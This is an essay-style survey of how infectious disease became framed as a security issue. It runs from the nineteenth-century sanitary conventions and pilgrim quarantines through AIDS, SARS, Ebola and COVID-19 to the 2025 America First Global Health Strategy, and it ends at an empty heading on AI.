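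Some special treatment of pilgrims was reasonable, since they traveled in large crowds and Mecca had repeated epidemics. But there was no medical reason for treating soldiers and first-class passengers more leniently, because they could catch cholera too. British and French officers also associated the pilgrimage with pan-Islamic politics and resistance to colonial rule, and the quarantine gave them some control over people they distrusted politically.

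### The diseases on the list

For most of this period, the conventions dealt with cholera, plague and yellow fever. White attributes this to the threat these three diseases posed to Europe and its trade. The early conventions covered no disease that was endemic in Europe, and they did nothing to stop these three from spreading out of Europe to other regions. Yet Europeans had carried smallpox to the Americas and Africa, where it devastated Indigenous peoples. Delegates did not take up measures against smallpox and typhus until 1926.

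Tuberculosis and malaria killed people every year but were not on the list. The technical defense of this choice is that inspecting ships can delay a disease arriving from elsewhere but does little about one already common on both sides of a border. This defense is weaker for influenza, which was still missing from the list in 1951. Influenza killed some 15 million people in 1918–19 by the estimate Ersoy and colleagues use, and others put the toll much higher.

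### Did the rules guard Europe against the East?

Huber and White both argue that the conferences served imperial interests. Huber argues that they aimed to preserve imperial traffic while cholera continued elsewhere, and that their solutions did not benefit everyone equally. Some participants were open about this. Adrien Proust, a longtime French delegate and father of the novelist Marcel Proust, regarded the countries where an epidemic began as a kind of barrier protecting Europe, according to *In Search of a Lost Father*.

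White's *Epidemic Orientalism* describes how officials moved sanitary controls from European ports to colonial points of departure. White finds the same attitudes among local administrators. In 1901, officials in Cape Town responded to plague by forcing most of the city's black African population into a segregated camp. A year earlier, authorities in Honolulu had quarantined Chinatown but exempted neighboring businesses owned by white Americans. The fires they then set to burn contaminated buildings got out of control and destroyed most of Chinatown. These were local decisions, so they are better evidence of the prejudice surrounding the conventions than of what the conventions required.

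The Asian and Middle Eastern delegates had their own aims. European delegates in 1851 called the Ottoman Empire a breeding ground for cholera, and the Ottoman physician Bartoletti replied that the disease had invaded in 1830, before there was a quarantine system. In 1874, most delegates wanted to relax quarantine, but the Ottoman mission, with Greek support, kept the strict rules of 1866 in force. The Ottoman government also quarantined trains from Europe during the 1892 cholera outbreak there, and twenty years later it was still asking for tighter rules than the other states would accept. Like the French, its delegates wanted protection from disease arriving from India, and at the 1897 conference one of them said that Britain had the main responsibility for controlling Indian pilgrims.

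At the 1866 conference, Persian delegates also argued that the length of quarantine should match the disease's incubation period. One of them, Mirza Malkom Khan, answered his colleagues' condescension by saying that he came "from the centre of Asia" and hoped for leniency, which would "only heighten your superiority". Egypt had little say over the quarantine station it financed at al-Tur, but the 1938 conference gave it the task of setting up the council that would supervise quarantine in the region.

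This evidence corrects the picture of passive victims, but the relationship was still unequal. Working from Ottoman archives, Ersoy and colleagues conclude that many of the conferences' decisions extended the capitulations, the treaties that gave foreigners legal privileges in the empire. In 1894, an Ottoman delegate told his British counterpart that he had been "boiling internally" while the conference tried to legislate for Turkey.

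The conferences also made scientific cooperation easier. Physicians from rival states compared evidence on incubation and disinfection, and in 1911–12 they agreed on what "healthy," "suspect" and "infected" meant. In 1907, twelve states founded a permanent office in Paris to collect information on epidemics. Ersoy and colleagues credit the conferences with making epidemics rarer and milder, though this is hard to establish. Huber instead attributes the decline of cholera in Europe to public health campaigns and better treatment.

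### State interests before health security

Governments that took part in these conferences used treaties, sanitary boards and port regulations to hold people who had committed no crime under armed guard indefinitely, without first having to declare a security emergency. The airport waiting zones that modern states have created through ordinary law are a close parallel. A health problem can therefore lead to coercion without the vocabulary of health security, which counts against the view that this vocabulary is the main cause of such coercion.

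The conferences are less decisive evidence on the broader question of framing. Europeans were frightened and described cholera as an Asian invader, so the conferences do not show how governments act when they are calm or choose neutral words. Descriptions of pilgrims as the typical carriers of disease also helped determine who was quarantined.

Commercial interests protected most shipping from harsh measures, because the governments that wrote the rules would have lost money from the delays. Delaying pilgrims did those governments little harm, and the Muslim delegates who protested lacked the influence to prevent it.

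### From the conventions to the WHO regulations

Commercial motives were still prominent when WHO was founded. White quotes a 1945 report to the US Congress that supported an international health organization and pointed out that countries with high living standards "buy most of our goods". WHO took over the sanitary conventions in 1948, and in 1951 its member states adopted the International Sanitary Regulations. According to Stowman's *International Sanitary Regulations*, these replaced thirteen agreements dating from 1903 to 1946. They kept the old aim of maximum protection with minimum interference.

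The new list had six diseases: cholera, plague, yellow fever, smallpox, typhus and relapsing fever. Pilgrims remained a separate category. The text printed in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (1952), defines a "pilgrim ship" as one sailing to or from the Hejaz during the pilgrimage season with at least one pilgrim per 100 tons. It also provides for special stations where officials would apply sanitary measures to pilgrims.

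In 1969, member states renamed the rules the International Health Regulations and dropped typhus and relapsing fever from the list. The version published by the United Nations (1971) specifies that cholera includes the "El Tor" type, named after the quarantine station where researchers had first isolated it from pilgrims. A 1981 amendment removed smallpox after its eradication, according to *IHR amendments and the “pandemic agreement”*, so the list once again contained only cholera, plague and yellow fever. American doctors first described AIDS that same year, but the Regulations did not require governments to report it. Member states kept the fixed list until 2005.

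## How infectious disease became a national security issue

In October 1988, when WHO's regulations still did not list AIDS, a working group at the US Department of Defense issued a report that examined, among other things, how HIV might affect American security. Susan Peterson mentions the report in *Epidemic Disease and National Security* (2002). The military took an early interest, but scientists did more to spread the idea that new diseases endanger the state.

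### The American campaign on emerging infections

In 1989, the virologist Stephen Morse organized a conference in Washington on "emerging viruses", meaning viruses that have recently appeared in people or are spreading to new places. In 1992, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, published *Emerging Infections*. Rushton (2009), in *HIV/AIDS and Security in the UN System*, describes it as one of the earliest prominent reports to call AIDS a threat to national security. The scientists were addressing their own government, which was receptive. In 1996, Vice President Al Gore published "Emerging Infections Threaten National and Global Security", and President Clinton gave the Department of Defense a role in watching for outbreaks abroad.

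In *From AIDS to swine flu*, McInnes breaks the campaign's argument into steps. Antibiotics and better hygiene seemed to have defeated infectious disease after the Second World War. Then new diseases began to appear, at a rate of about one a year by 2000, and air travel, crowded cities and closer contact with animals helped them spread. Individuals, states and economies were therefore in greater danger, and governments needed better surveillance and more cooperation.

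McInnes objects to which facts the argument selects, though he does not deny them. The argument draws attention to sudden outbreaks and away from malaria and tobacco, and it favors drugs and quarantine over addressing causes such as intensive pig farming. It also places the source of disease outside the West, and he sees traces of colonial ideas about backward customs in this. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, Egypt slaughtered its pigs. This hurt the livelihoods of the Christian minority, who kept most of them, and left more garbage in the streets, because the pigs had been eating it.

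### AIDS at the Security Council

In January 2000, Gore chaired the UN Security Council's first meeting on AIDS. Richard Holbrooke, the American ambassador to the UN, had worked to put AIDS on the Council's agenda. The Council can impose sanctions and authorize war, so there is a case for treating any issue on its agenda as a matter of international security. Gore told the members that HIV threatened "the very institutions that define and defend the character of a society" and weakened armies and peacekeepers, as quoted in *The history of AIDS exceptionalism*. The American government was thus the securitizing actor, and the other Council members were its audience.

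In July 2000, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1308*. In the preamble, the Council stated that the AIDS pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". This is weaker than declaring AIDS a threat to international peace and security, which is how people often describe the resolution. The numbered paragraphs, which contain the Council's requests, deal mainly with peacekeepers. The Council encouraged governments to offer their troops education, treatment, and voluntary and confidential testing, and asked the Secretary-General to arrange more training.

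Rushton doubts that the audience was persuaded. He uses British diplomatic telegrams to show that many of the countries that supplied peacekeepers opposed the resolution, and that British officials privately worried it exceeded the Council's authority. Russia and China said nothing at the meetings, and France was initially opposed. In the final days, negotiators also removed a clause beginning with "Decides", the verb the Council uses to commit itself. Rushton infers that members could vote for the resolution without accepting its claims, because vetoing action on such a human tragedy would have looked terrible.

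Other scholars count AIDS as a complete case of securitization. *Securitizing HIV/AIDS*, a study of China, cites several who think it met every test, with new budgets and policies counting as the emergency measures. The dispute is mostly about what qualifies as an emergency measure. AIDS was securitized if any new policy counts, but Rushton is right if the measures have to break ordinary rules, because the measures that followed were AIDS advisers in peacekeeping missions, condoms, awareness cards and free voluntary tests. The Council returned to AIDS in 2001, 2003 and 2005, let the subject drop in 2007, and passed another resolution on it in 2011.

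This is one of the rare cases in which governments used security language while feeling little threat to themselves, and the measures stayed mild. That is evidence against the hypothesis that security framing alone can push health into emergency politics.

### Anthrax, SARS and the meanings of "security"

In the autumn of 2001, a few weeks after the September 11 attacks, somebody mailed anthrax spores to American senators and news organizations, and five people died. The anthrax had been spread with hostile intent, which Wæver thought environmental problems lacked. The Bush administration argued to Congress for defenses against biological attack. The resulting laws included the Project BioShield Act of 2004, which helped establish a procedure for authorizing drugs and devices in an emergency before full testing. *From security to risk* (McInnes and Roemer-Mahler, 2017) explains that the Food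 and Drug Administration can also approve some drugs on evidence from animals, because deliberately exposing people to diseases such as anthrax would be unethical. Congress had written exceptions to the normal rules into permanent law. In 2010, the FBI concluded that the sender had been a scientist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory.

SARS raised a different concern, economic disruption. The 2002–03 outbreak killed fewer than 1,000 people but cost economies tens of billions of dollars, largely because people were afraid to travel and trade. This time WHO made the security case to its member states, and in 2005 they agreed to broader rules on detecting and reporting outbreaks. WHO subtitled its 2007 *World Health Report* "global public health security in the 21st century".

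By then "security" could mean protecting health, protecting trade, or defending against biological weapons and terrorism, as Calain and Sa'Da (2015) distinguish in *Coincident polio and Ebola crises expose similar fault lines*. They add that this ambiguity matters greatly for global surveillance. A health ministry that reports an outbreak may think it is helping doctors, while whoever receives the report may be looking for a weapons program.

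A gentler tradition began with a 1994 UN report on "human security", which meant protecting individual people rather than states. Gro Harlem Brundtland used "security" in this sense when she led WHO, arguing that a world with a billion deprived and vulnerable people is unsafe, according to *Dimensions of Health Security*. She wanted the rich to care about poverty, but her argument also gave them a reason to ask which poor people were dangerous.

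### Soldiers against Ebola

The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2013 killed fewer than 12,000 people. The virus is relatively hard to catch because it spreads mostly through bodily fluids, but it causes gruesome symptoms and had no approved vaccine or cure. In September 2014, the Security Council adopted Resolution 2177, which called the outbreak a threat to international peace and security. That was stronger language than it had used for AIDS, which at its worst killed more than 2 million people a year.

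In September 2014, WHO Director-General Margaret Chan warned the UN Security Council about state failure, and President Obama told a UN meeting that the Ebola outbreak threatened the stability of countries recovering from war. Governments needed less persuading than in 2000, when the Council debated AIDS. That month, the United States sent 3,000 military personnel to Liberia, and the UN Secretary-General created the first UN emergency health mission. People's Health Movement's *Framing of health as a security issue* (2017) attributes these decisions to fear that Ebola would reach Western countries. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) had declared the epidemic out of control in June. The delay is consistent with this explanation, but also with ordinary slowness.

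Fear had led Liberia to close most of its border crossings in July and other countries to restrict travel. In Resolution 2177, the Council pressed governments to end the isolation of the affected countries, partly because the restrictions were damaging their economies. In this case, the security claim came after the border closures and supported reopening.

China, Britain, France, Germany and Canada also sent military personnel. Together, the foreign forces built treatment centers, trained health workers, treated patients and helped organize contact tracing and quarantine. Most observers thought these forces had been pivotal, according to Wenham, although their effect is difficult to separate from that of local communities and civilian staff. The concentration on Ebola also led to sharp declines in childhood vaccination and maternal care in the affected countries.

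### Attention and money

The best argument for securitizing a disease is that it brings attention and money the disease would not otherwise get. Dennis Altman, a political scientist quoted by Rushton, pointed out that a "health issue" belongs to one ministry, often a weak one, while a security issue goes to the top of the government. In *The HIV-AIDS national security nexus*, Feldbaume (2009) used 27 interviews and a literature review to trace the link between HIV/AIDS and national security from 1985 to 2007, and concluded that it had played a major and underrated role in efforts against the pandemic.

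The largest example is the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), which George W. Bush announced in January 2003 with a promise of $15 billion over five years. That is $3 billion a year, or about one-twentieth of the $61.1 billion in total development aid that donor countries gave in 2003. The program has since spent more than $100 billion, and the American government credits it with saving about 25 million lives. If security language was even partly responsible for PEPFAR, that language is hard to regard as simply harmful.

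It is uncertain how much the security argument contributed to the growth in AIDS funding. Rushton says that PEPFAR was at least partly a response to the security agenda, but Bush introduced it to Congress as "a work of mercy". The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, another very large funder, grew out of a 2001 session of the UN General Assembly at which few speakers mentioned security. The security argument probably persuaded some people whom the humanitarian argument would not have, and probably neither would have been enough alone.

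The evidence is clearer for sudden outbreaks. The American government provided $5.4 billion in emergency money for Ebola and $1.1 billion for Zika. Latin American campaigns against the mosquitoes that carry Zika also reduced dengue and yellow fever. But emergency funding tends to end with the emergency. In 2015, an international conference raised $3.4 billion for West Africa's recovery, but health systems there struggled to absorb it, and donors soon turned to Zika and to refugees.

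Supporters of securitization draw the opposite lesson from this decline in interest. *To prepare for future threats, treat health security as national security* (2025), an Australian opinion article in The Strategist, criticizes governments for losing interest after COVID-19 and argues that the national defense strategy should include pandemics. One of its examples is Australia's National Action Plan for Health Security, whose funding ended in 2023 even though the plan already had "security" in its name.

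### Elbe's dilemma

Stefan Elbe's *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006) is the standard discussion of whether the gains from treating HIV/AIDS as a security issue, which he accepted, outweigh the drawbacks. Elbe argued elsewhere that the link between HIV/AIDS and security was partly accurate, since soldiers are a high-risk group who can spread the virus and can therefore help reduce its transmission.

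He saw two dangers in treating AIDS as a security issue. The first is that security language moves the response away from civil society and toward armies and intelligence agencies, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people living with HIV. The second is the logic of threat and defense. A government that fights AIDS to protect itself will do so only as far as its own interests require, and it can put elites and soldiers first in line for treatment. Describing the disease as an overwhelming threat also makes life harder for patients, because it undermines activists' years of work to persuade the public to see HIV as a manageable illness and its carriers as ordinary people.

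Elbe concluded that securitization theory cannot resolve the dilemma. This seems right, because the theory explains how an issue becomes a security matter but offers no way to judge how many lives would justify a given loss of liberty. But the dangers of security language can also arise without it. Cuba began confining people with HIV to sanatoriums in 1986, long before the Security Council discussed AIDS.

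The factual claims about AIDS as a security threat did not hold up well. In 2002, the analyst P. W. Singer wrote that because of AIDS "militaries could crumble, states could fall". In 2005, Tony Barnett and Gwyn Prins reviewed the evidence for UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS program, whose director had been a leading supporter of the security argument. They found that writers had copied infection rates for armies from one secondary source to the next until guesses were treated as facts. That is a reason for caution about the 50 percent rate that Wenham cites for some African armies. In 2007, Pieter Fourie found that the predicted social breakdown had not occurred, and in 2010 Alex de Waal concluded that AIDS had done no significant harm to international peace and security.

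The warnings probably worked in part, since treatment kept teachers, soldiers and officials alive. But the predicted collapses also did not happen in the years before most patients could get the drugs, when infection rates in southern Africa were already high.

The failed prediction had a political consequence that Elbe's dilemma leaves out. Rushton thinks the 2005 review contributed directly to AIDS falling off the Council's agenda, even though the pandemic in Africa was still getting worse. Advocates had based their case for action on the claim that AIDS could lead to state collapse, and the Council's interest declined as that claim weakened.

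### Wenham's three shifts

By 2019, Wenham thought that global health had become "oversecuritized". She described three changes.

Health security originally referred to fast-spreading, unfamiliar diseases without good treatments. Wenham lists topics that people have since tried to bring under the term, including mental health, contraception, counterfeit medicines, climate change, salty school lunches and Brexit. She thinks none of these attempts has fully succeeded, but that together they tire the audience, which may then ignore a warning about a truly dangerous outbreak. She acknowledges that WHO's 2007 report already defined health security broadly, so advocates may only be using the term as WHO intended.

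Armies have long done medical research and disaster relief, but mostly within their own borders or in supporting roles. Wenham argues that the foreign deployments of 2014 turned security rhetoric into a physical military presence. In West Africa, governments called on soldiers as a last resort. When Zika arrived soon after, Brazil's government used them from the start, declaring war on the mosquito and deploying 60 percent of its armed forces to spray insecticide and educate the public. International guidelines reserve foreign military help for disasters where no comparable civilian alternative exists. Wenham worries that health systems will come to depend on armies that may be busy with a war, or that recently fought against the people they are supposed to help.

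Health workers have become targets during Ebola epidemics. In Guinea, residents attacked Ebola teams and drove some of them into hiding. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where another Ebola epidemic began in 2018, armed groups burned treatment units, and militiamen killed a senior WHO official in 2019. Soldiers and police escorted the health workers, which could make them look like one side in a conflict. Attacks also interrupt contact tracing, so the virus spreads further.

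The third claim is the most serious and the hardest to prove. Wenham says only that the attacks are "perhaps" a consequence of militarization, and she mentions other causes, including distrust of the government, poor consultation with residents, and suspicion that foreign companies wanted the land. Escorts may also be a response to attacks already happening, in which case removing the soldiers could make things worse in the short term.

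Wenham wants to keep health security because she credits it with money, new institutions and unusually good international cooperation. She proposes a scale with "global health emergency" at the top, followed by crises, threats and concerns. Soldiers might then help in emergencies but not in routine preparation. Selgelid and Enemark, in *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics*, discuss a similar restriction that would limit securitization to rapidly spreading pathogens. That limit would exclude AIDS, which spreads slowly but has killed thousands of times as many people as Ebola. Wenham's scale avoids this problem, but advocates would still have reason to claim the top level for their issue. She partly concedes this when she notes that issues lower on the scale might lose attention.

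### The fake vaccination campaign in Abbottabad

The best-known example of what can go wrong is the fake hepatitis B vaccination campaign that the CIA arranged in Abbottabad, Pakistan, in 2011. The CIA hoped to get DNA from Osama bin Laden's children to confirm that he was living in a house there. The attempt failed, American forces killed bin Laden anyway, and *The Guardian* revealed the scheme that July. Wenham writes that the CIA used polio workers, but the People's Health Movement identifies the vaccine as hepatitis B.

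Polio workers nevertheless suffered the consequences. Pakistan was one of the few countries where polio still circulated, and militants who controlled parts of its northwest boycotted vaccination campaigns. The government sent soldiers and police to protect the vaccinators, and attackers then targeted the guards as well. An attack in April 2016 killed seven people. Children who missed the vaccine remained vulnerable and could pass the virus on. An operation against terrorism had therefore weakened protection against a disease that WHO treats as an international emergency.

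In 2014, after a public outcry, the Obama administration promised that the CIA would not use vaccination programs for spying again. The promise did not cover other health programs, and later that year journalists reported that the American aid agency USAID had used HIV prevention workshops in Cuba as cover for encouraging political opposition.

The CIA needed a reason to enter a house, and vaccination gave it one that people trusted. It did not have to call hepatitis a security threat to do this. The case is therefore weak evidence against security language and stronger evidence against involving intelligence agencies in health programs. The deception was also not the only cause of the boycott, since a study by Jonathan Kennedy also blames American drone strikes. But it gave militants a true story to tell about vaccinators, which years of official denials could not have undone.

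### From threats to risks

Treating health as a security issue may bring in soldiers and create suspicion. McInnes and Roemer-Mahler examine whether talking about global health *risks* instead makes the subject less political. They find that it makes the subject seem less political, because "risk" sounds scientific and global disasters seem to concern everyone equally, but that political choices remain.

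The first case is a group of policy documents from around 2014 to 2016. In epidemiology, a risk is a probability that someone can estimate, such as a smoker's chance of lung cancer. The documents use the word for events whose probability nobody can calculate. Bill Gates, for example, argued that governments should prepare for pandemics even though "we can't compute the odds". The World Economic Forum ranked pandemics among the top five global risks by impact, but never among the top five by likelihood. A commission of experts compared spending $4.5 billion a year on preparation with possible losses of $6 trillion during the century. Almost any precaution looks cheap next to a loss that large.

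McInnes and Roemer-Mahler object that calling infectious disease a global risk makes spending on it hard to oppose without seeming negligent. The measures are much the same as under health security, such as surveillance, medicine stockpiles and emergency procedures for approving drugs. They mainly address what rich countries fear, while diarrheal disease kills about 750,000 infants in Africa every year and is not called a global risk. By hiding this choice of priorities behind neutral language, they argue, officials leave poor countries less room to negotiate and may eventually undermine the legitimacy of the whole system.

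Under riskification in Corry's sense, governments would have worked on bad housing, dirty water and understaffed clinics. In practice, officials mostly adopted the word "risk" and kept preparing for a catastrophe.

The second case is how three organizations described the 2014 Ebola epidemic. WHO spoke mostly about medicine, though its Director-General also raised economic and security dangers when addressing the Security Council. The Council spoke mostly about security, with some attention to economies, women and humanitarian needs. MSF spoke almost entirely about patients and the spread of the disease. McInnes and Roemer-Mahler conclude that organizations define a risk according to their own values and interests, and that each definition leads to a different remedy.

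This case is a flawed test of the change from threats to risks. McInnes and Roemer-Mahler see no functional difference between being "under threat" and being "at risk", so they count the Council's security language as one way of talking about risk. They therefore cannot use the case to show what happens when officials replace one word with the other.

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) has traditionally been wary of working with armies, and it avoided security language during the 2014 Ebola epidemic. Yet on September 2, two weeks before the Security Council adopted Resolution 2177, its president, Joanne Liu, asked governments at the UN to send military as well as civilian teams trained to contain biological hazards. Her argument was medical: patients were dying and her staff could not cope. She reminded the governments that many of them had "invested heavily in biological threat response". Fear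 of bioterrorism after 2001 had driven much of that investment, and by 2014 there were few comparable civilian teams for MSF to ask for.

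## Global health security and humanitarian biomedicine

MSF, which asked governments for those teams, is also the standard example of what the anthropologist Andrew Lakoff named *humanitarian biomedicine*. In 2010, he divided global health into two "regimes", this one and *global health security*, each with its own organizations, tools and idea of which problems matter most. Global health security regards outbreaks as threats to states and populations and relies on detection, preparedness and rapid response. Humanitarian biomedicine treats diseases that are already killing poor people, on the principle that every life counts equally.

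### Lakoff's distinction, feature by feature

| | Global health security | Humanitarian biomedicine |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | New or returning infections that could cause a catastrophe, such as a new influenza | Treatable diseases that already kill, such as malaria and tuberculosis |
| Whose health | Mainly people in wealthy countries, and the services they depend on | Sick people in places with weak health systems, such as Haiti |
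| Organizations | National agencies such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and WHO | Charities such as MSF, and foundations such as the Gates Foundation |
| Tools | Surveillance, outbreak investigation, containment, stockpiles | Drugs, tests and direct care |
| Reason for crossing borders | An outbreak abroad may spread | Suffering matters wherever it happens |
| Time | A future outbreak | Present suffering |

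Many differences between humanitarian biomedicine and global health security arise because the first addresses current disease and the second addresses possible future outbreaks. Someone planning a tuberculosis program can look up how many people died of the disease last year and where. Planners have no such data for a pandemic that has not happened, so they imagine one and work out what they would need. Lakoff traces this practice to the early Cold War, when American civil defense officials planned for the aftermath of a Soviet nuclear attack. *Crisis! How emergency preparedness logic changes global health policy* (2018), an article about Lakoff's book *Unprepared*, reports that officials later applied it to earthquakes and floods and, from the 1990s, to infectious disease.

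Preparedness planners worry most about what Lakoff calls vital systems, the services that keep the economy and the state running. A severe influenza pandemic could leave hospitals and power stations without staff. Malaria kills several hundred thousand people a year, but steadily and mostly among young children in Africa, so it seldom threatens those systems.

Planners can also prepare only for what they can imagine. Lakoff partly blames this limit for the scale of the 2014 Ebola epidemic, because authorities had contained earlier outbreaks of the same strain fairly easily and did not imagine a catastrophe.

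### What "global health" hides

Officials who speak of "global health" seldom say whether they mean global health security or humanitarian biomedicine. In *Further reflections on “Two Regimes of Global Health”*, a post on the blog of the journal *Humanity*, Lakoff argues that the phrase sounds virtuous and apolitical, so public health agencies, religious groups and philanthropists can all support it. It lets them avoid questions on which they would disagree: which diseases to target, whom to protect, and how.

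Global health security relies on a global system for warning of outbreaks, but countries organize their responses nationally, which matters politically. A clinic in a poor country may report the first cases of a new influenza, but the stockpiled drugs, vaccine contracts and spare hospital beds are in rich countries. Rich governments rarely have to defend this arrangement as long as everyone calls it "global health".

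Lakoff also thought critics of the 2009 swine flu response missed the point when they accused WHO of exaggerating the danger to please drug companies. Wealthy governments had spent years preparing for bird flu, with plans, emergency centers and advance contracts for vaccine. Once swine flu triggered these preparations, he argued, politicians had no choice but to use them. "No choice" is too strong, since a government could have ordered less vaccine. But his account suggests that, besides framing and fear, preparations for one emergency can contribute to the slide into emergency politics by committing a government to a response before anyone knows how bad the next emergency is.

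Global health security loses credibility when the catastrophe it prepares for does not happen. Humanitarian biomedicine treats many chronic conditions, but its donors respond to acute emergencies, so those conditions are neglected again when the visible emergency is elsewhere. Health programs that gave up the language of security would therefore still depend on the politics of emergency, because charities rely on emergencies too.

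### Whether the two regimes are rivals

During the Ebola epidemic, MSF worked alongside national health agencies, WHO and foreign armies. Sophie Harman and Clare Wenham, who studied the response, concluded that the health security and humanitarian sectors depend on each other, as Lakoff had conceded in 2010. They placed the main division instead between medical humanitarians such as MSF and a global health establishment that includes WHO.

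In *Global health governance responds to COVID-19* (2023), Denis Kennedy tested Lakoff's distinction more systematically. He and two assistants gathered 486 press releases, statements and commentaries on COVID-19 that the CDC, MSF and WHO published between January 2020 and March 2022. They searched these for 122 terms from earlier research. Sixty were typical of global health security, such as "surveillance" and "threat", and 62 of humanitarian biomedicine, such as "equity" and "access". They checked the hits in context, so that a passing mention of a defense minister did not count as security language.

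The CDC and MSF fitted the distinction well. Of the CDC's 20 most frequent terms, 18 belonged to health security, while seven of MSF's top ten were humanitarian. WHO, which scholars usually describe as a leading promoter of health security, had five of each in its top ten. It used far less security language after the first two months and wrote mostly about equity and access for the next two years.

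When the CDC wrote about protecting someone, it meant Americans 52 percent of the time, while WHO most often meant vulnerable groups (28 percent), followed by people in general and the whole world. WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called vaccine nationalism "epidemiologically and economically self-defeating", because the virus would keep circulating and changing wherever people lacked vaccines. This argument joins global health security and humanitarian biomedicine by making fair access a condition of everyone's security.

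The contrast between the CDC and MSF partly reflects Kennedy's method. "America" and "United States" counted as security terms, and an American agency will use its country's name in almost everything it publishes. The finding about WHO is more informative because it went against expectations, though COVID-19 is an easy case for combining the regimes because once a pandemic has begun, the feared outbreak is already causing suffering. WHO's change of language did not persuade rich governments, which gave their own citizens boosters while COVAX, a WHO-sponsored program to share vaccine between countries, struggled to get doses.

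Interviews with people who work in the field show more overlap than official statements do. For *Four moral models of global health security*, Butcher, Kingori and Parker (2026) interviewed 38 professionals between June 2021 and April 2022 and found four ways of thinking about health security.

1. *The threat model* covers sudden, large-scale outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Its moral basis is preventing mass death and keeping society stable.
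2. *The collective model* covers any health problem that countries have to tackle together. One interviewee included tobacco, because its manufacturers operate across borders.
3. *The reframing model* accepts the security label because the money comes with it, then directs the money toward the needs of poor countries.
4. *The humanitarian model* puts present suffering first, whatever its cause, and often rejects or ignores the label.

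Butcher and colleagues illustrate the difference with the bird flu that infected American cattle in 2024. Someone using the threat model would worry about it because it might become a human pandemic. A humanitarian might give it lower priority than the war in Ukraine, where people were already suffering.

Many interviewees combined views from several models, and the only diseases that all of them counted as health security problems were COVID-19 and Ebola. Some interviewees from poorer countries held the threat view, so it is not only a Western concern. But about three-quarters of the interviewees worked in high-income countries, so we cannot infer from the interviews how common the view is elsewhere.

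### Security for whom, and from what

The strongest evidence that the regimes conflict concerns who benefits. Rushton (2011) argued in *Global Health Security* that, despite complaints about vague definitions, policymakers largely agreed that health security meant protection from fast-spreading infections, biological weapons and HIV/AIDS. Of the ten leading causes of death worldwide, governments widely treated only HIV/AIDS as a security issue, and they almost never described diarrheal disease or road deaths as one. Policymakers wanted to protect states, and in practice mostly Western ones.

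Rushton found the same priorities in the International Health Regulations. With a few exceptions, states must report only events that could spread across borders or lead to restrictions on travel and trade. The 2005 revision also requires poor countries to invest in surveillance, though their own people may need other things more. Brazil complained at a WHO meeting in 2008 that "global health security" had no agreed meaning. Rushton thought the meaning was fairly clear and that the real dispute was over its political consequences.

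Supporters of health security reply that preparedness and basic care share staff, laboratories and clinics. Rushton accepts part of this, since surveillance depends on ordinary health services, and he allows that poor countries may benefit in the long run. When one interviewee in the study by Butcher and colleagues was asked to set up an Ebola testing laboratory in Sierra Leone, they treated it as a request for a laboratory that could also test for viral hepatitis, a pressing local need.

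But sharing staff also creates competition for them. A nurse in an Ebola unit cannot vaccinate children at the same time, which probably contributed to the fall in vaccination during the 2014 epidemic. The request did not call for hepatitis testing, and the laboratory would do it because one professional read the request generously. A single investment can therefore serve both goals, but whether it does depends on who decides what the staff and laboratories do between emergencies.

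Treating more diseases as security threats would not settle the conflict. Butcher and colleagues point out that if governments did this with malaria, they might concentrate on stopping mosquitoes from spreading to new areas instead of giving bed nets to people already at risk.

An essay in Think Global Health proposes replacing the concept of global health security with human solidarity and the right to life. It argues that the revised regulations gave rich countries better warnings without requiring them to provide money or technology in return. That criticism is fair, but the essay is less convincing when it blames the security concept for the nationalism of the COVID-19 years, because frightened governments might have hoarded vaccine under any concept. It also does not explain why governments that ignored WHO's appeals for solidarity during the pandemic would respond to them afterward.

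### The American strategy of September 2025

Rushton wanted governments to be explicit about who benefits from global health security, and the American government has since been very explicit. In the foreword to the U.S. State Department's *America First Global Health Strategy* (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "stop outbreaks before they reach our shores" and to be generous "in a way that directly benefits the American people". By then, the Trump administration had dismantled USAID, withdrawn from WHO and cut annual spending on global health by nearly 70 percent, according to Think Global Health's *The New America First Global Health Strategy*.

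The America First Global Health Strategy justifies US work abroad on grounds of health security and trade, but the diseases it covers are largely those of humanitarian biomedicine. Besides outbreaks, it covers HIV, tuberculosis, malaria and polio, and it sets out the future of PEPFAR (Think Global Health, *Questions for the America First Global Health Strategy*). The State Department promised to pay for all front-line supplies and health workers while the agreements with recipient countries last, but it also plans to buy from American companies (Pietsch, 2025, *US Announces ‘America First’ Global Health Strategy*).

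Recipient governments would take on more responsibility under the new US global health strategy. Miolene (2025), in *The US reveals its 'America First' global health strategy*, describes a shift from programs run by charities toward agreements with governments, which have to invest their own money. The agreements have time limits and, according to Talcott's *State Department revamps global health aid around bilateral deals* (2025), enforceable terms. The State Department also intends to bring the data systems and laboratories it funds into one central system, according to *Goals and Gaps*, a set of recommendations from the anti-poverty campaign group ONE.

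The most demanding terms concern outbreaks. AllMind AI's *State Department Plans New Framework to Advance America First Global Health Strategy* lists three that American officials planned to include. A partner country would have to tell the United States about an outbreak within one day, share pathogen samples within five days, and defer to the US Food and Drug Administration on the emergency use of medicines. AllMind AI is a news aggregator summarizing planning documents, so the final agreements may differ. If they keep the third term, foreign health ministries would in effect adopt the emergency procedure Congress developed after the anthrax attacks, through a contract signed outside an emergency.

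The sanitary conventions rewarded countries for reporting outbreaks by limiting trade restrictions against them. The American plan instead offers time-limited aid, and countries send their warnings to one government rather than to WHO.

One reasonable argument for the strategy is that countries that pay for their own clinics are less exposed when donors lose interest. Lakoff saw this exposure as a weakness of humanitarian biomedicine. BMJ Group's *Promise and gaps in America First strategy for global health* also describes the strategy as a turn away from the chaos of the preceding cuts, although the strategy's title clashes with the tradition of international cooperation. But a deadline helps only governments that can afford to start funding the clinics themselves by then.

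The strategy shows that the features in Lakoff's table do not always occur together. A program can treat malaria and still exist mainly to protect people elsewhere, so its list of diseases is little help in judging whom it serves. A better test is what happens when the interests of donor and recipient diverge, for example when a country with many tuberculosis patients sends few travelers to the United States.

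### Future catastrophe and present harm from AI

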